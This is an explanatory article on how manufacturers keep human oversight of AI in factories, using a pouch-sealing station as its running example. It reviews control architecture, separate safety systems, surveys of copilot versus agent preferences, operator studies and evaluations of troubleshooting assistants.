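# Human oversight of AI in factories: why manufacturers favour assistance and error detection over autonomous control

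## How a factory is controlled and what AI can be allowed to do there

Human oversight of AI in factories means the ways people keep control of decisions about machines and processes that AI helps run. Factories used automatic control long before machine learning, and most of that control needs no human approval from one second to the next. The open question is how much control manufacturers should give to software that learned its behaviour from data. So far they have used such software mostly to help people find faults, follow procedures, record expertise and spot defects, and much less often to change how a machine runs.

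Earlier attempts to remove people from factories give manufacturers some reason for caution. *Augmented Workforce* (Moencks, Roth and colleagues, 2021) describes General Motors' plan in the 1980s for "lights-out" plants staffed only by robots, where computer-guided trolleys went off course and painting robots sprayed each other. Some forty years later, Tesla removed a complex network of conveyor belts that had slowed its production. Both cases involved conventional robots and conveyors, so they are weak evidence about what a trained model can do today. The paper uses them to introduce the alternative, the operator assistance system, which supports or extends a person's mental or physical abilities during industrial work. Here, an operator is the person who runs a machine, line or control room, and the manufacturer or plant owner is the company that owns the plant.

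Some packaging lines seal plastic pouches by pressing the film between two heated jaws. If the jaws are too cool, the seal leaks, and if they are too hot, the film melts. Suppose the jaws should stay at 150 °C, but over a few shifts the temperature at the jaw face falls to 143 °C while an ageing sensor still reads 150 °C. Weak seals start to appear as a result. An AI system could explain the likely fault to the operator, flag the bad seals from camera images, propose a new temperature setting, or change the setting on its own.

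All four could draw on the same data, but they differ in how much harm an error can do. A wrong explanation wastes half an hour of a technician's time, while a wrong temperature can spoil every pouch until somebody notices. Raising the target temperature could also hide the underlying fault, because it would fix the weak seals for a while but leave the failing sensor in place.

### From the sensor to the production plan

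Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and computes a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or switch, carries out the correction. The cycle then repeats, at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes. These loops have long been automatic because people often cannot respond that fast or that consistently.

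The controller at the sealing station would be a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs a fixed control program for a machine or cell. A small line may need little more. A refinery or chemical plant has many control loops to coordinate, so its operators use a distributed control system (DCS), in which a supervisory controller sends setpoints to local controllers and collects data from them. Operators watch the process and can change setpoints on screens. At the next level up, site-wide software schedules production and stores past readings in databases called historians. The company's business systems are above that.

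Engineers commonly number these layers from 0 to 5, using the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other US and foreign agencies, uses this model to show where AI fits. The table below condenses its entries and adds a possible example of each at the sealing station.

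| Level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA lists | At the sealing station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of training data; spotting large deviations | Jaw temperature readings |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and holding a known safe state | A flag when the jaws heat up unusually slowly |
| 2 | DCS and operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator | A warning that the heater is drawing more power than usual |
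| 3 | Site-wide production software and historians | Predicting maintenance; recommendations to operators | A forecast that the sensor needs replacing |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Large language models and AI agents for workflow; analysis of plant and business data together | A report that links leaking pouches to one film supplier |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, according to CISA. Large language models (LLMs), which produce text from text and other inputs, typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. AI agents are models that work toward a goal by calling software tools over several steps. The table mixes established uses with potential ones and gives no counts, so it shows where AI can fit but not how common each use is.

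Most entries at the lower levels are forms of detection or prediction. The exception is at level 1, where a model that balances loads or holds a safe state can affect equipment directly. But a model's closeness to the machine does not reliably show how much authority it has. A model inside the PLC may only raise an alert, while a planning system several levels up can change what the whole line makes tomorrow.

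Changing anything in the lower layers is slow. Plants often have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, and NIST calls for both the vendor and the user to test software updates thoroughly before installation. OT components commonly stay in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office IT. A model that its developer wants to retrain every month would be hard to fit into these schedules.

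### Why the safety system stands apart

Normal control keeps a process inside its operating limits, and when it fails, something else has to act. *Control systems*, technical guidance from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes process control from alarms, which call for an operator's attention, and from protection systems. A protective trip brings equipment to a safe state once a limit is passed. An interlock blocks a dangerous action before it happens, whether an operator or the control system commands it. It would also block a dangerous command that an AI issued through the control system.

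Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities usually provide this protection through a safety instrumented system, with sensors, logic and actuators designed to bring the plant to a safe state whatever the normal controls do. A sealing station would more likely have guards on the jaws and a simple over-temperature cut-out, but the same reasoning applies.

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), an industry guidance document, gives five reasons for keeping safety systems separate from normal control. The first is to avoid shared failures. If the cut-out took its reading from the same ageing sensor as the PLC, one sensor fault would disable both the control and the protection against bad control. Engineers also change normal control far more often than the safety system, and separation lets them do so without disturbing the safety system. It also makes the safety system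 easier to validate, helps to secure it against unauthorised changes, and reduces the analysis needed to show that both systems are sound.

Separate protection limits the harm a bad AI output can do. If a model sets the jaws to 220 °C, a cut-out with its own sensor and logic will still switch off the heater. The cut-out will not respond to a setting of 143 °C, which endangers nobody but ruins the product. Separate protection therefore makes AI in normal control easier to accept on safety grounds, but it does not reduce the risk to product quality.

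Protection systems can be separated from control systems to different degrees. The 61508 Association describes arrangements ranging from fully "air-gapped" equipment, through separate controllers on a shared network, to a single controller that does both jobs, sometimes on the same processor. In 2017, shared networks were becoming more common, but there were still few single controllers. HSE asks for protection that is "sufficiently independent" of control, which leaves the plant owner to show what is sufficient.

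Operators can also be part of the protection. According to HSE, designers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to act correctly one in ten times that action is needed. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the figure may reach one in a hundred. If a hazard arose once a year and the operator were the only protection, the one-in-ten assumption would imply one failure per decade. These are planning values for emergencies, not measurements of people checking AI, but they show why process engineers do not treat human monitoring as a complete safeguard.

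### Fixed programs and trained models

A PLC at the sealing station might hold the temperature with a rule that engineers call PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative. Write *e* for the error, the setpoint minus the measured temperature. The heater power *u* is then

*u* = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ∫*e* d*t* + *K*_d d*e*/d*t*

The first term responds to the present error, the second to error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer chooses the three constants. The same PLC may also run ladder logic, a notation that resembles a relay wiring diagram. For example, it might stop the jaws and light the alarm if the jaw temperature is below 140 or above 160 °C. Anyone with the training can read that rule, trace which input triggers which output, and test it at 139, 140, 160 and 161 degrees. Given the same inputs and stored state, the program produces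 the same result.

A trained model gets its rule from examples, not from a programmer. To build a seal inspector, developers collect images that people have labelled good or bad, and a training procedure adjusts many numerical weights until the outputs match the labels. Emmanouilidis, Waschull and colleagues (2021), in *Human in the AI Loop in Production Environments*, trained a model this way on product images from Philips. They had 400 samples, half good and half bad, and in the basic experiment used 200 for training and 100 each for validation and testing. An inspector could not learn from reading the weights which scratches count as defects. The evidence that such a model works is its score on examples it did not train on, and that evidence weakens when the factory changes, for instance when a new supplier delivers film with a matt finish.

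An image classifier with frozen weights will normally return the same score for the same image, much as a PLC gives the same output for the same inputs. Unlike the PLC's output, the classifier's score is hard to predict for an image unlike any in its training set. LLMs may also give different answers to the same question because, as CISA notes, their engineers usually build in randomness.

CISA counts ladder logic and some safety instrumented systems as AI that does not use machine learning. By this broad definition, AI has been controlling factories for decades, but CISA's guidance concentrates on machine learning, LLMs and agents.

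A trained model can also help control a process without replacing the PLC, which gives it much less power than the term "AI control" suggests. One control loop can supply the setpoint for another, so an AI can provide a new target just as an operator would by typing it in. The PLC's fixed program still does the fast work, and it can reject setpoints outside a set range, such as 145 to 155 °C.

### Who decides and who acts

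An AI system can be given different levels of authority. At the sealing station, it might tell the operator that seals have been getting weaker since two o'clock, or recommend a setpoint of 156 °C, which the operator can enter or ignore. Both are assistance, because a person decides and acts. At the next level, called human in the loop, the system prepares the change and waits for the operator to press "approve". With a human on the loop, the system makes the change while the operator watches and can reverse it. At the highest level, it makes changes with nobody assigned to watch. The last two levels are autonomous control, since no one approves each change. Some process plants use autonomous controllers that learn by trial and error.

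CISA draws a coarser line, between passive systems, whose recommendations go through the plant's existing procedure for changes, and active ones, which directly influence control. Other writers use "in the loop" more broadly. NIST applies it to a monitoring station where a person reads sensor values and which has no direct connection to any actuator. Emmanouilidis and colleagues include people who label training data as well as those who validate recommendations or select and execute actions. A buyer who hears that a product keeps a human in the loop should ask what that human does, because they may only have labelled training data.

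A single scale of authority also leaves out a useful option, which is to automate some functions more than others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each function can have its own level of automation. The packaging plant could automate the first two almost completely, with a camera photographing every pouch and a model grading every image, and still leave the setpoint to the operator. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. An operator who used to pull pouches off the belt and squeeze them now judges whether an alert is real, which is a different skill.

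The model describes a system's design better than it predicts how people will behave. A diagram can show a person at the decision step without that person deciding anything in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to David Kaber, agree with him that such models may fail to describe what operators do in complex systems, and that predictions differ from real-life observations.

Toyota arrived at a similar division long before machine learning. It calls the principle *jidoka*, loosely "automation with a human touch", and traces it to the looms of its group's founder, Sakichi Toyoda, including an 1896 power loom that stopped by itself when the weft thread broke. In Toyota's plants, a machine that detects an abnormality stops, a display board called an *andon* lights up, and a person comes to deal with the problem. Workers can also stop the line by pulling a cord. Toyota UK's *Jidoka* calls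 these two forms mechanical and human jidoka, and says the benefit is that people don't have to watch machines all day. Toyota also insists that people do a job well by hand before building abnormality detection into equipment.

Jidoka gives a machine full authority to stop without approval, but none to adjust itself and carry on. The sealing station could follow the same pattern, with a model that may halt the jaws at once and a setpoint that only the operator may change. A false alarm would then stop production for a few minutes, whereas a mistaken adjustment could leave the station making leaky pouches while its light stayed green. This arrangement depends on stopping being cheap and safe, as it is for a loom. Many industrial processes run continuously, and NIST describes unexpected outages of the systems that control them as unacceptable. In a chemical plant, stopping may itself be expensive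 or dangerous.

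## What manufacturers and shop-floor workers say they want from AI

Surveys suggest that manufacturers would rather have AI that assists people than AI that works by itself. But most of these surveys mostly reflect managers' views, and most come from companies that sell software or advice to manufacturers. Researchers have talked to far fewer machine operators. Those operators mostly welcomed help with faults, but some did not want advice on how to set their machines, and most were worried about surveillance.

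### A preference for copilots

Rootstock Software's *State of AI in Manufacturing* (2025) provides the most direct evidence. Rootstock sells enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which companies use to manage orders, stock and production. It commissioned the research firm Researchscape to survey 369 manufacturers in the US, the UK and Canada between October and December 2024, all at organisations with at least 100 employees. Given a choice between AI "copilots" and "agents", 53% preferred copilots, 22% preferred agents, and 25% were unsure.

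If the 369 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, too small to explain the gap. About seven in ten of those with a preference chose copilots, but a quarter of all respondents had no view, so the 53% majority is fairly thin.

The wording matters too. Rootstock Software defined copilots as AI that offers recommendations or support while people keep control of final decisions, and agents as fully autonomous AI that performs tasks "without human intervention". Raj Badarinath, the company's chief product and marketing officer, later used a stronger phrase, describing agents as operating "without human oversight" in *New survey says manufacturers prefer AI copilots over autonomous agents*, an article in the trade magazine Smart Industry.

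These phrases describe different systems. With a human on the loop, the AI at the sealing station would act without intervention on most days, but a person would always oversee it. Respondents could choose only between the two extremes, so the 53% does not show whether manufacturers would accept that arrangement.

The question also did not mention machines. The respondents' companies used AI for inventory management (28%) and customer service (28%) more often than for quality control (20%) or predictive maintenance (18%), so some respondents who rejected agents may have been thinking of customer-service chatbots. The result is decent evidence that manufacturers want people to make final decisions in general, but weaker evidence about who should control machine settings such as jaw temperature.

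The figure is also two years old, and there is no earlier one to compare it with because Rootstock had not asked about copilots and agents before. Rootstock Software's *2026 State of Manufacturing Technology Survey* (2026), which covered 520 people who lead digital transformation at manufacturers in North America, Europe and Asia, did not repeat the question. AI agents have improved a great deal since late 2024, and preferences may have changed as a result.

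### Why managers can prefer copilots and still expect agents

Another survey, by Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells cloud computing, seems to point the other way. Of the 216 senior manufacturing leaders polled in North America and Europe, 74% expected AI agents to manage between 11% and 50% of routine production decisions without human approval by 2028, according to Smart Industry's *Study* (2025).

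This does not contradict the Rootstock result, because people can prefer one thing and expect another, especially if they think their competitors will leave them no choice. *Manufacturing insights* presents a 2026 survey by the accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton, in which 45% of manufacturers named competitive pressure as the main reason for AI adoption.

The forecast is also limited. It covers only routine decisions, and people or existing software would still make 50% to 89% of those. An agent at the packaging plant might reorder film and choose which batch runs next, while the operator kept control of the jaw temperature. A manager could expect this arrangement and still choose "copilot" in Rootstock's survey.

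There is some doubt about what the 74% agreed to. The version of the announcement in Industrial Equipment News' *Manufacturers See More AI on the Factory Floor in 2026* gives the same percentages but leaves out "without human approval". If the original question also left out that phrase, some respondents may have counted decisions that an agent prepares and a person approves. Only 21% of the same leaders considered their operations fully ready for AI, and 89% expected people and AI to work together more on the factory floor.

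Another 2026 survey found that 62% of respondents were testing or planning to deploy agents that can make decisions autonomously, according to Analytics Insight's *AI Adoption in Manufacturing Reaches an Inflection Point in 2026*. That figure includes companies that only plan to deploy agents, so it is better evidence of interest than of use.

Each sponsor's result suits what it sells. Rootstock Software advertises a "human-first approach" to AI, while Ozgur Tohumcu, who runs the automotive and manufacturing business at AWS, told Smart Industry that manufacturers can move to "true autonomous decision-making". Both results may well be right, but I would give them more weight if they came from an independent source.

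### How much AI manufacturers already use

Estimates of adoption vary widely because the surveys count different things. In Rootstock Software's 2026 survey, 94% of respondents used some form of AI, a category that includes software for administrative work. *State of Manufacturing Industry 2026*, a survey of 1,200 manufacturers by the software vendor Parsec, puts adoption at 72%, but only 10% had adopted AI and automation at scale across their networks. *AI manufacturing must start with workers* (Holmes, 2026) cites a 2025 Deloitte survey of 600 executives at large companies, in which 29% reported using AI at the facility or network level.

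Many manufacturers' AI projects are still small. Deloitte, which advises manufacturers, surveyed more than 140 of them for *AI in Manufacturing 2026*. The survey reports that 84% get measurable value from AI, but that companies have scaled only about one in five uses across their sites. Grant Thornton found that 48% of manufacturers were still only piloting AI, compared with 34% of companies across all industries.

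Deloitte's respondents used AI most in quality (62%), production (57%) and logistics or supply chain (49%). The survey category closest to autonomous control, "physical AI / closed-loop systems", stood at 18%, compared with 42% for machine learning and 40% for generative and agentic AI. The 18% may not be the share of manufacturers that let AI run equipment. The three figures add up to exactly 100, so they may be shares of all reported uses rather than of companies, and the category could also include robots that do not adjust a process.

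People who work in plants seem to use AI for tasks even further removed from running the machines. A supplier of process control services writes in Automation World's *Leveraging AI To Close Knowledge Gaps* that more than 70% of plant professionals use AI, mostly for productivity and learning rather than operations.

Many manufacturers may be unable to install autonomous control yet, so low use does not prove that they dislike it. Some are also poorly prepared for a failure. Only 7% of manufacturers in the Grant Thornton survey had a tested plan for responding to an AI incident, and only 12% were confident that they could pass an independent audit of how they govern AI. Unprepared manufacturers have good reason to keep a person in charge of changes, even if they have no objection to autonomous control.

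### What engineers and managers say in interviews

Interviews give a better idea of why people want to keep control. *Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing* (Edwards, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) draws on 33 interviews at 28 companies and other organisations. The MIT Initiative for New Manufacturing funded the study. Most interviewees were engineers, founders or executives. Eight of the organisations develop AI or engineering software, and the researchers found participants through professional networks and referrals, so the sample does not represent manufacturers as a whole.

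Much of what these people wanted from AI was relief from paperwork. An engineer at a small electronics manufacturer complained about typing the same information into the company's systems and comparing old and new revisions of a design. Another described customers who scan old parts lists and send them as PDFs, which somebody then has to retype. The general manager of an electronics manufacturer was open to AI drafting such work for engineers to check.

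Edwards and colleagues call human verification "non-negotiable" across the safety-critical and regulated fields they studied. At large aerospace companies, for example, engineers use AI to suggest solutions, but people validate them. This is partly because engineers are used to tools that give consistent results they can explain. One engineer at a defence robotics company said that its current software is deterministic, and that this is how the company shows its work.

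Even interviewees who insist on human review in some settings accept automation in others, apparently where mistakes have minor consequences or where the automation has a record of working. An engineer at Cyvl, which uses AI to inspect roads, said that misjudging the severity of a pothole matters little because the repair takes similar effort either way. At Saunders Electronics, which assembles circuit boards, an engineer said that staff already trust automatic optimisation of machine programs in everyday production.

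But most of these examples come from engineering offices, and correcting a parts list before production starts is quite different from correcting a machine while it is running.

### What operators hope for and fear

*Factory Operators’ Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (Kernan Freire, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of operators' views. Over two years, the researchers tested AI assistants at two detergent factories in different European countries. The factories ran around the clock and could switch between more than a hundred detergents, usually with two operators on each line. The researchers analysed 251 comments from 40 participants, including operators, managers and technicians. Some managers and operators took part more than once.

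The assistants helped operators find and record solutions to production problems. They ranged from a researcher imitating an assistant over a headset to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 language model. Managers had started the project to raise production and shorten training.

Operators mostly liked the idea of help with faults. One saw a significant advantage in looking up what the team had done the last time a problem occurred. Another estimated that a team lost about half an hour a day on each line, apparently by solving problems it had solved before. Several participants thought new operators would benefit most. One expected the assistant to reduce training time, while another thought it would make new operators more independent without directly shortening their training.

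Advice on machine settings was more controversial. Managers had noticed that some operators ran the lines much faster than others, and they wanted everyone to follow a single best practice. One version of the assistant therefore recommended raising or lowering the line speed and explained why. An experienced operator objected that settings depend on the product and the condition of the line, and that everyone has their own approach. Another wanted to know how colleagues had reached higher speeds. The researchers eventually concentrated on faults, where everybody could see the benefit.

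Operators could ignore the recommendations, so this disagreement was not about autonomous control. Some of them were defending their own judgement against a standard that management wanted. The Rootstock result could easily mislead a plant owner here, because operators may still resist a copilot that leaves every decision to them if they see it as management's way of telling them how to work.

Surveillance caused an even clearer conflict. The researchers installed cameras that tracked people along the line as anonymous stick figures, so that the assistant could tell which machine an operator was near. Factory employees could not see the tracking data. The workers' council and all the operators the researchers spoke to approved the system, but somebody then put a sticker over one of the cameras. Managers wanted the system repaired, but the researchers treated the sticker as a refusal and switched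 the tracking off.

According to Kernan Freire and colleagues, most operators had concerns about privacy, particularly about managers watching them or judging their performance unfairly. Most still agreed to share sensitive data, such as their location, if managers could not see it. One wanted cameras along the whole line because he thought half-measures were pointless. The sticker suggests that formal approval can hide objections that workers do not feel safe raising openly.

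In this study, the worry about loss of skill came more from the researchers than from the operators. Loss of skill is not among the 20 subthemes into which the researchers sorted the comments. They do name overreliance on AI and less fulfilling work as risks, and they describe operators as deeply proud of their expertise.

Operators and managers also distrusted each other for reasons that had little to do with AI. Some managers thought operators were idle or hid what they knew, while operators said they were too busy to write reports. One technician recalled that the factory had bought tablets for documentation seven years earlier and that nobody had adopted them. Several operators doubted that management would commit to the new assistant any more than it had committed to earlier tools.

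Managers did not simply want to take control away from operators. One said the assistant would benefit operators as long as it remained a support tool and they remained "the main actor in the work". An operator similarly called it useful as a supportive tool "but not a solution".

These findings come from two factories that make the same kind of product. Nobody offered the operators a machine that adjusted itself, so the findings show how they reacted to assistance, but not whether they would prefer it to autonomous control. Management initiated the project, which may have made some operators less candid. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, so complaints about vague answers may no longer apply, though a better model would not settle the dispute over cameras.

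Involving workers earlier and for longer might help. Holmes, a consultant with almost 30 years in textile and furniture manufacturing, argues that operators and maintenance managers should help shape an AI project before the company decides what to buy. The detergent factories consulted their workers' councils, but only at the start, when many details were still unclear. Kernan Freire and colleagues concluded that the councils should have stayed involved.

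### Which reasons for caution are about autonomy

People give many reasons for being careful with AI, but only some explain why they would prefer a copilot to an agent. One test is whether the problem would go away if a person had to approve every change. The table applies this test to the main reasons. The percentages come from different questions, so they do not rank the reasons.

| Reason for caution | Who raised it | Would human approval solve it? |
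|---|---|---|
| Disruption to production | 79% in Deloitte's 2026 survey | Partly, if the person notices a bad change |
| Safety | Aerospace engineers; a manager at a detergent factory | Partly, but bad advice can also be dangerous |
| Responsibility for mistakes | Kernan Freire and colleagues | Partly, since a person makes the decision but may rely on bad information |
| Missing expertise | 45% in Rootstock's 2024 survey; 35% in Deloitte's | No |
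| Integration with existing systems | 44% in Rootstock's 2024 survey | No, though an agent may need deeper access |
| Cost | 43% in Deloitte's survey; 37% in Rootstock's | No |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | 51% in Deloitte's survey | Mostly not, since assistants also need company data |
| Job losses | 17% in Rootstock's 2024 survey | Partly, since assistants can also reduce staffing |
| Surveillance | Operators at the detergent factories | No |

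Lack of expertise, difficult integration and high costs are among the most common complaints. All three apply to assistants as well as agents, so they help explain why manufacturers adopt AI slowly, but not why they would choose one kind over the other. Data protection is a similar obstacle. The head of manufacturing at a defence technology company told Edwards and colleagues that the company looks for AI it can run on its own premises because it has to protect customers' data. That requirement would rule out many cloud-based assistants too.

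Disruption to production is the reason most likely to concern autonomy. But Deloitte's category is broad, and a badly planned installation or a cyberattack could also stop a line. Only 15% of the same respondents named system or model reliability as a risk, so the 79% were probably not all thinking of an AI that makes bad decisions.

Fear of losing jobs can explain only part of the preference for copilots. Badarinath suggests in Smart Industry that apprehension may lie behind some of it, and the share of respondents who thought AI would take their job rose from 12% in 2023 to 17% in 2024. But even if all of that 17% chose copilots, they would make up only about a third of the people who did. In Rootstock Software's 2026 survey, 28% expected AI to reduce headcount, but half expected it to make employees more satisfied or productive.

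Cost is a particularly weak explanation for why manufacturers prefer assistance. An assistant leaves the operator's wages in place, so a manufacturer that cared only about cost might well choose an autonomous agent. Cost has not stopped companies from planning to spend more, either. In Rootstock Software's 2024 survey, 82% of respondents planned to increase their AI budgets, even though 37% called high implementation costs a barrier and 24% said the return was unclear. Deloitte's finding that 84% of manufacturers already get measurable value from AI relies on self-reports, so it does not settle whether the spending pays off. A proper test would compare the output and costs of similar plants before and after they adopted AI.

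## Assistants for troubleshooting and operator guidance

Operators at the detergent factories found AI easiest to accept when it helped with faults. A troubleshooting assistant uses the plant's own documents and data to answer questions about a faulty machine, and people do the repair. Experts who graded such assistants found that most of the answers were right, but enough were wrong that an operator should check an answer before acting on it. It is less certain that the assistants shorten repairs, because the main figures come from the companies that sell the assistants.

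### From a weak seal to a repair

At the sealing station, the ageing sensor still reads 150 °C although the jaws have cooled to 143 °C, so the PLC raises no alarm and gives no fault code to look up. The operator instead types the symptoms into the assistant: seals have been peeling open since two o'clock, and the jaw temperature looks normal.

Many assistants respond using retrieval-augmented generation, which means finding relevant documents first and having an LLM answer from them. Software prepares for this by cutting manuals and maintenance records into short passages. Pulse, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *FactoryLLM*, used passages of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), each overlapping the next by 200. Another model converts every passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the operator's question, and the software looks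 for the passages whose numbers are most similar. A common measure of the similarity between a question *q* and a passage *p* is

similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The result is close to 1 when the two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction. FactoryLLM gives the LLM the ten closest passages.

For the peeling seals, a good search would return the manual page that lists likely causes, such as low temperature, low pressure or dirty jaws. It might also return a repair record from two years ago, when a failing sensor caused the same symptom. A separate query would fetch recent readings from the historian, which show a steady temperature but slightly lower heater power. The jaws may therefore be cooler than the reading, because cooler jaws lose less heat and need less power to stay at a steady temperature.

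The LLM then drafts an answer with links to its sources. It might list a drifting sensor as the most likely cause, followed by dirty jaws, and suggest holding a separate thermometer against the jaw face. The operator does this and measures 143 °C. A technician replaces the sensor, quality staff look for leaky pouches from earlier shifts, and the operator records the symptom, the measurement and the cause so that later searches can find them.

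The thermometer reading does more to identify the cause than the LLM's ranking of causes. If the thermometer had shown 150 °C, the operator would have lost only a few minutes to the wrong suggestion before moving on to cleaning the jaws. An assistant can therefore be useful even if its first guess is often wrong, as long as it suggests checks that are quick and safe.

### How well retrieval works

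Pulse and colleagues, at Swinburne University of Technology in Australia, tested retrieval on the manuals for a self-driving vehicle that carries materials around a factory and for the software that manages a fleet of them. The two manuals came to about 600 pages, and each of the 30 test questions needed both for a full answer. One was about which port a set of side-mounted lasers plugs into and which software setting handles their data. Three openly available LLMs answered every question with the same retrieval settings.

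Other AI models scored the results on a scale from 0 to 1. Only about half of the retrieved passages were relevant, with average scores of 0.46 to 0.51, and six questions scored below 0.20. The answers scored 0.88 to 0.95 for "groundedness", a broad judgement of whether the retrieved text supports the answer. Pulse and colleagues conclude that their system effectively prevents hallucination, where a model makes things up.

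That conclusion is too strong, because the three models scored only 0.62 to 0.72 on "faithfulness", a stricter measure that checks each claim in an answer against the retrieved passages. Roughly a third of the claims had no support in those passages, the equivalent of two steps in a six-step answer about the sealing jaws. Neither measure shows whether an answer is right, since an assistant can faithfully repeat a passage about the wrong machine. The researchers had no reference answers for comparison, and no human expert graded the results.

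In *Intelligent Manufacturing Support*, Kapoor, Chawla and colleagues (2025) describe an "Equipment Assistant" they built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4 and the manuals for an injection moulding machine and a thermoformer, which heats and shapes plastic sheets. The researchers used Google's NotebookLM to generate test questions and answers from those manuals, and human experts verified them. Experts then rated the assistant's answers from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5 (completely correct). The assistant averaged 4.58, compared with 4.14 for GPT-4o, a general model without the manuals.

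The gap is fairly small, probably because a general model's training already covers a lot about shaping plastic. The manuals helped more with details of the machine. The experts found that GPT-4o made several critical errors on safety-related settings and the Equipment Assistant made fewer.

Even with the manuals, the assistant wrongly explained a button labelled "MCF OVERRIDE". It answered that the button bypasses limits on the mould's closing force, but it is for moving a carriage away from the forming station during setup. GPT-4o gave a different wrong answer. Both explanations sound plausible, and an operator who believed either one could set machinery moving unexpectedly.

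The Oak Ridge researchers also asked three colleagues with experience of manufacturing equipment to rate six of the assistant's answers. Average ratings ranged from 4 to 4.66 out of 5, but three people are too few to show how operators in general would respond. Their comments were more informative. One wanted the electrical values that would show whether a component needed replacing, and the reasoning behind a recommended clamp force. The participants also valued references that let them check an answer. Kapoor and colleagues say the assistant gave users a good starting point.

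### Fine-tuning, graphs and live data

Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples from the field, instead of having it look up documents for each question. This can make it better at a specialised task, but its answers become harder to trace to a page. A revised manual may also require new training, whereas with retrieval the plant can replace the old file.

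In *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, Damarla and Zhu (2026) compared fine-tuning with a form of search. They used multiple-choice questions from IBM researchers about which sensor readings reveal which failures in pumps, motors, turbines and other equipment. For example, one question is which of five measurements is most relevant to a fault in a motor's rotor windings, and the answer is current. They trained on 2,133 questions and tested on another 534.

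Their search method used no LLM at all. It compared each possible answer with options from the training questions, and scored it as follows:

score = average similarity to the two closest correct options − 0.75 × average similarity to the two closest incorrect options

The best version of this search got 73% right. A small LLM with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 55% right without fine-tuning and 88% with it.

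The researchers then reworded the questions, shuffled and relabelled the options, and added more wrong answers. The fine-tuned model's score fell to 41–43%, and the search's to 27–29%. Random guessing would score about 28% on the original questions. Much of the 88% therefore seems to come from familiarity with how the questions were written, and operators on different shifts will not describe a weak seal in the same words.

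Damarla and Zhu did not test an LLM that answers from retrieved documents, so their experiment does not show that fine-tuning beats retrieval-augmented generation. They also tested only one small model, and larger ones may handle rewording better.

A knowledge graph can also improve retrieval. It stores facts as links between things, so a graph for the sealing station might connect the sensor to low jaw temperature, and low jaw temperature to weak seals. Software can then follow the links from "peeling seals" to a page about sensor drift, even if the page never mentions seals. Fraunhofer Innovation Platform's *Why Maintenance Is Still a Struggle* describes a graph that links fault locations, symptoms, causes and corrective actions.

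*Trustworthy-by-Design Generative AI Assistants for Industrial Troubleshooting*, by Jadhav, Papadakis and Baryannis, describes a test of a graph-based assistant at a company that makes products to order. An LLM extracted candidate links from the company's documents, and experts checked them before they entered the graph. An expert then asked the assistant 20 questions. It answered 12 correctly using only similarity search, 15 when it also followed up to two links from each starting point, 17 with up to four links, and 16 with up to six. Following more links sometimes brought in irrelevant material.

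With only 20 questions, even the gap between 12 and 17 could be due to chance. The assistant also did worse on complex questions. Of 71 expert ratings, 48 gave full marks for correctness and 15 gave none. Every answer that the experts marked incorrect was also incomplete, and their comments pointed to missing items. A list that leaves out possible causes can be as unhelpful as a wrong one to somebody fixing a machine.

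The assistant in this study has seven AI agents with separate jobs. One compares the user's assumptions with the graph, so it could object if an operator asked how to adjust a pressure regulator that the machine does not have. This check depends on the graph being right, which requires expert review that Jadhav and colleagues describe as labour-intensive. Larger factories would need larger graphs. *Knowledge Graph Construction towards a Graph RAG-Enhanced Intelligent Maintenance Chatbot*, by Zhang, Schmidt and colleagues, describes work on a knowledge graph at Bosch, the German engineering company. According to Pulse and colleagues, that graph covered 49 documents from just five production stations.

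To find out when the heater's power began to fall, an agent has to query live or stored plant data, because manuals and graphs don't contain that information. It could easily pick the wrong sensor or the wrong hour. Giving the agent a fixed set of queries is one way to limit such mistakes. The drug company Bayer does this, according to IIoT World's *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?*, an article sponsored by HighByte, whose software Bayer uses. Bayer's agent can request only certain records from the plant's historian. Staff can now get production reports that they previously had to enter a clean room to collect.

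An agent that can only read data cannot change the jaw temperature, even if it misreads the records. But Martin Richter, who heads AI sales at Bosch Connected Industry, writes in Smart Industry's *Inside the rise of manufacturing ‘co-intelligence’ in real factory operations* (2025) that agents can also "issue instructions to equipment". A plant owner who buys an agent to answer questions should ask whether it also has permission to send commands.

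### Guiding a job one step at a time

Operators also need help when they know what to do but not how to do it. A work guidance system gives them the steps of a task in order, on a screen, by voice or through smart glasses. For a technician replacing the sensor at the sealing station, the first steps might be to isolate the power, wait for the jaws to cool, remove the old sensor and fit the correct replacement. The technician would then check the new sensor against a separate thermometer and run a few test seals before production restarts. The system could wait for a confirmation or measurement after each step, and these entries would also form a record of the job.

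Researchers have built operator assistants for assembly and for drilling aircraft panels. Pulse and colleagues reported that the drilling assistant reduced the mental load on untrained operators. Siemens (2026), the German industrial technology company, announced a project in January to give shop-floor workers spoken guidance and safety information through Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, but did not report any results.

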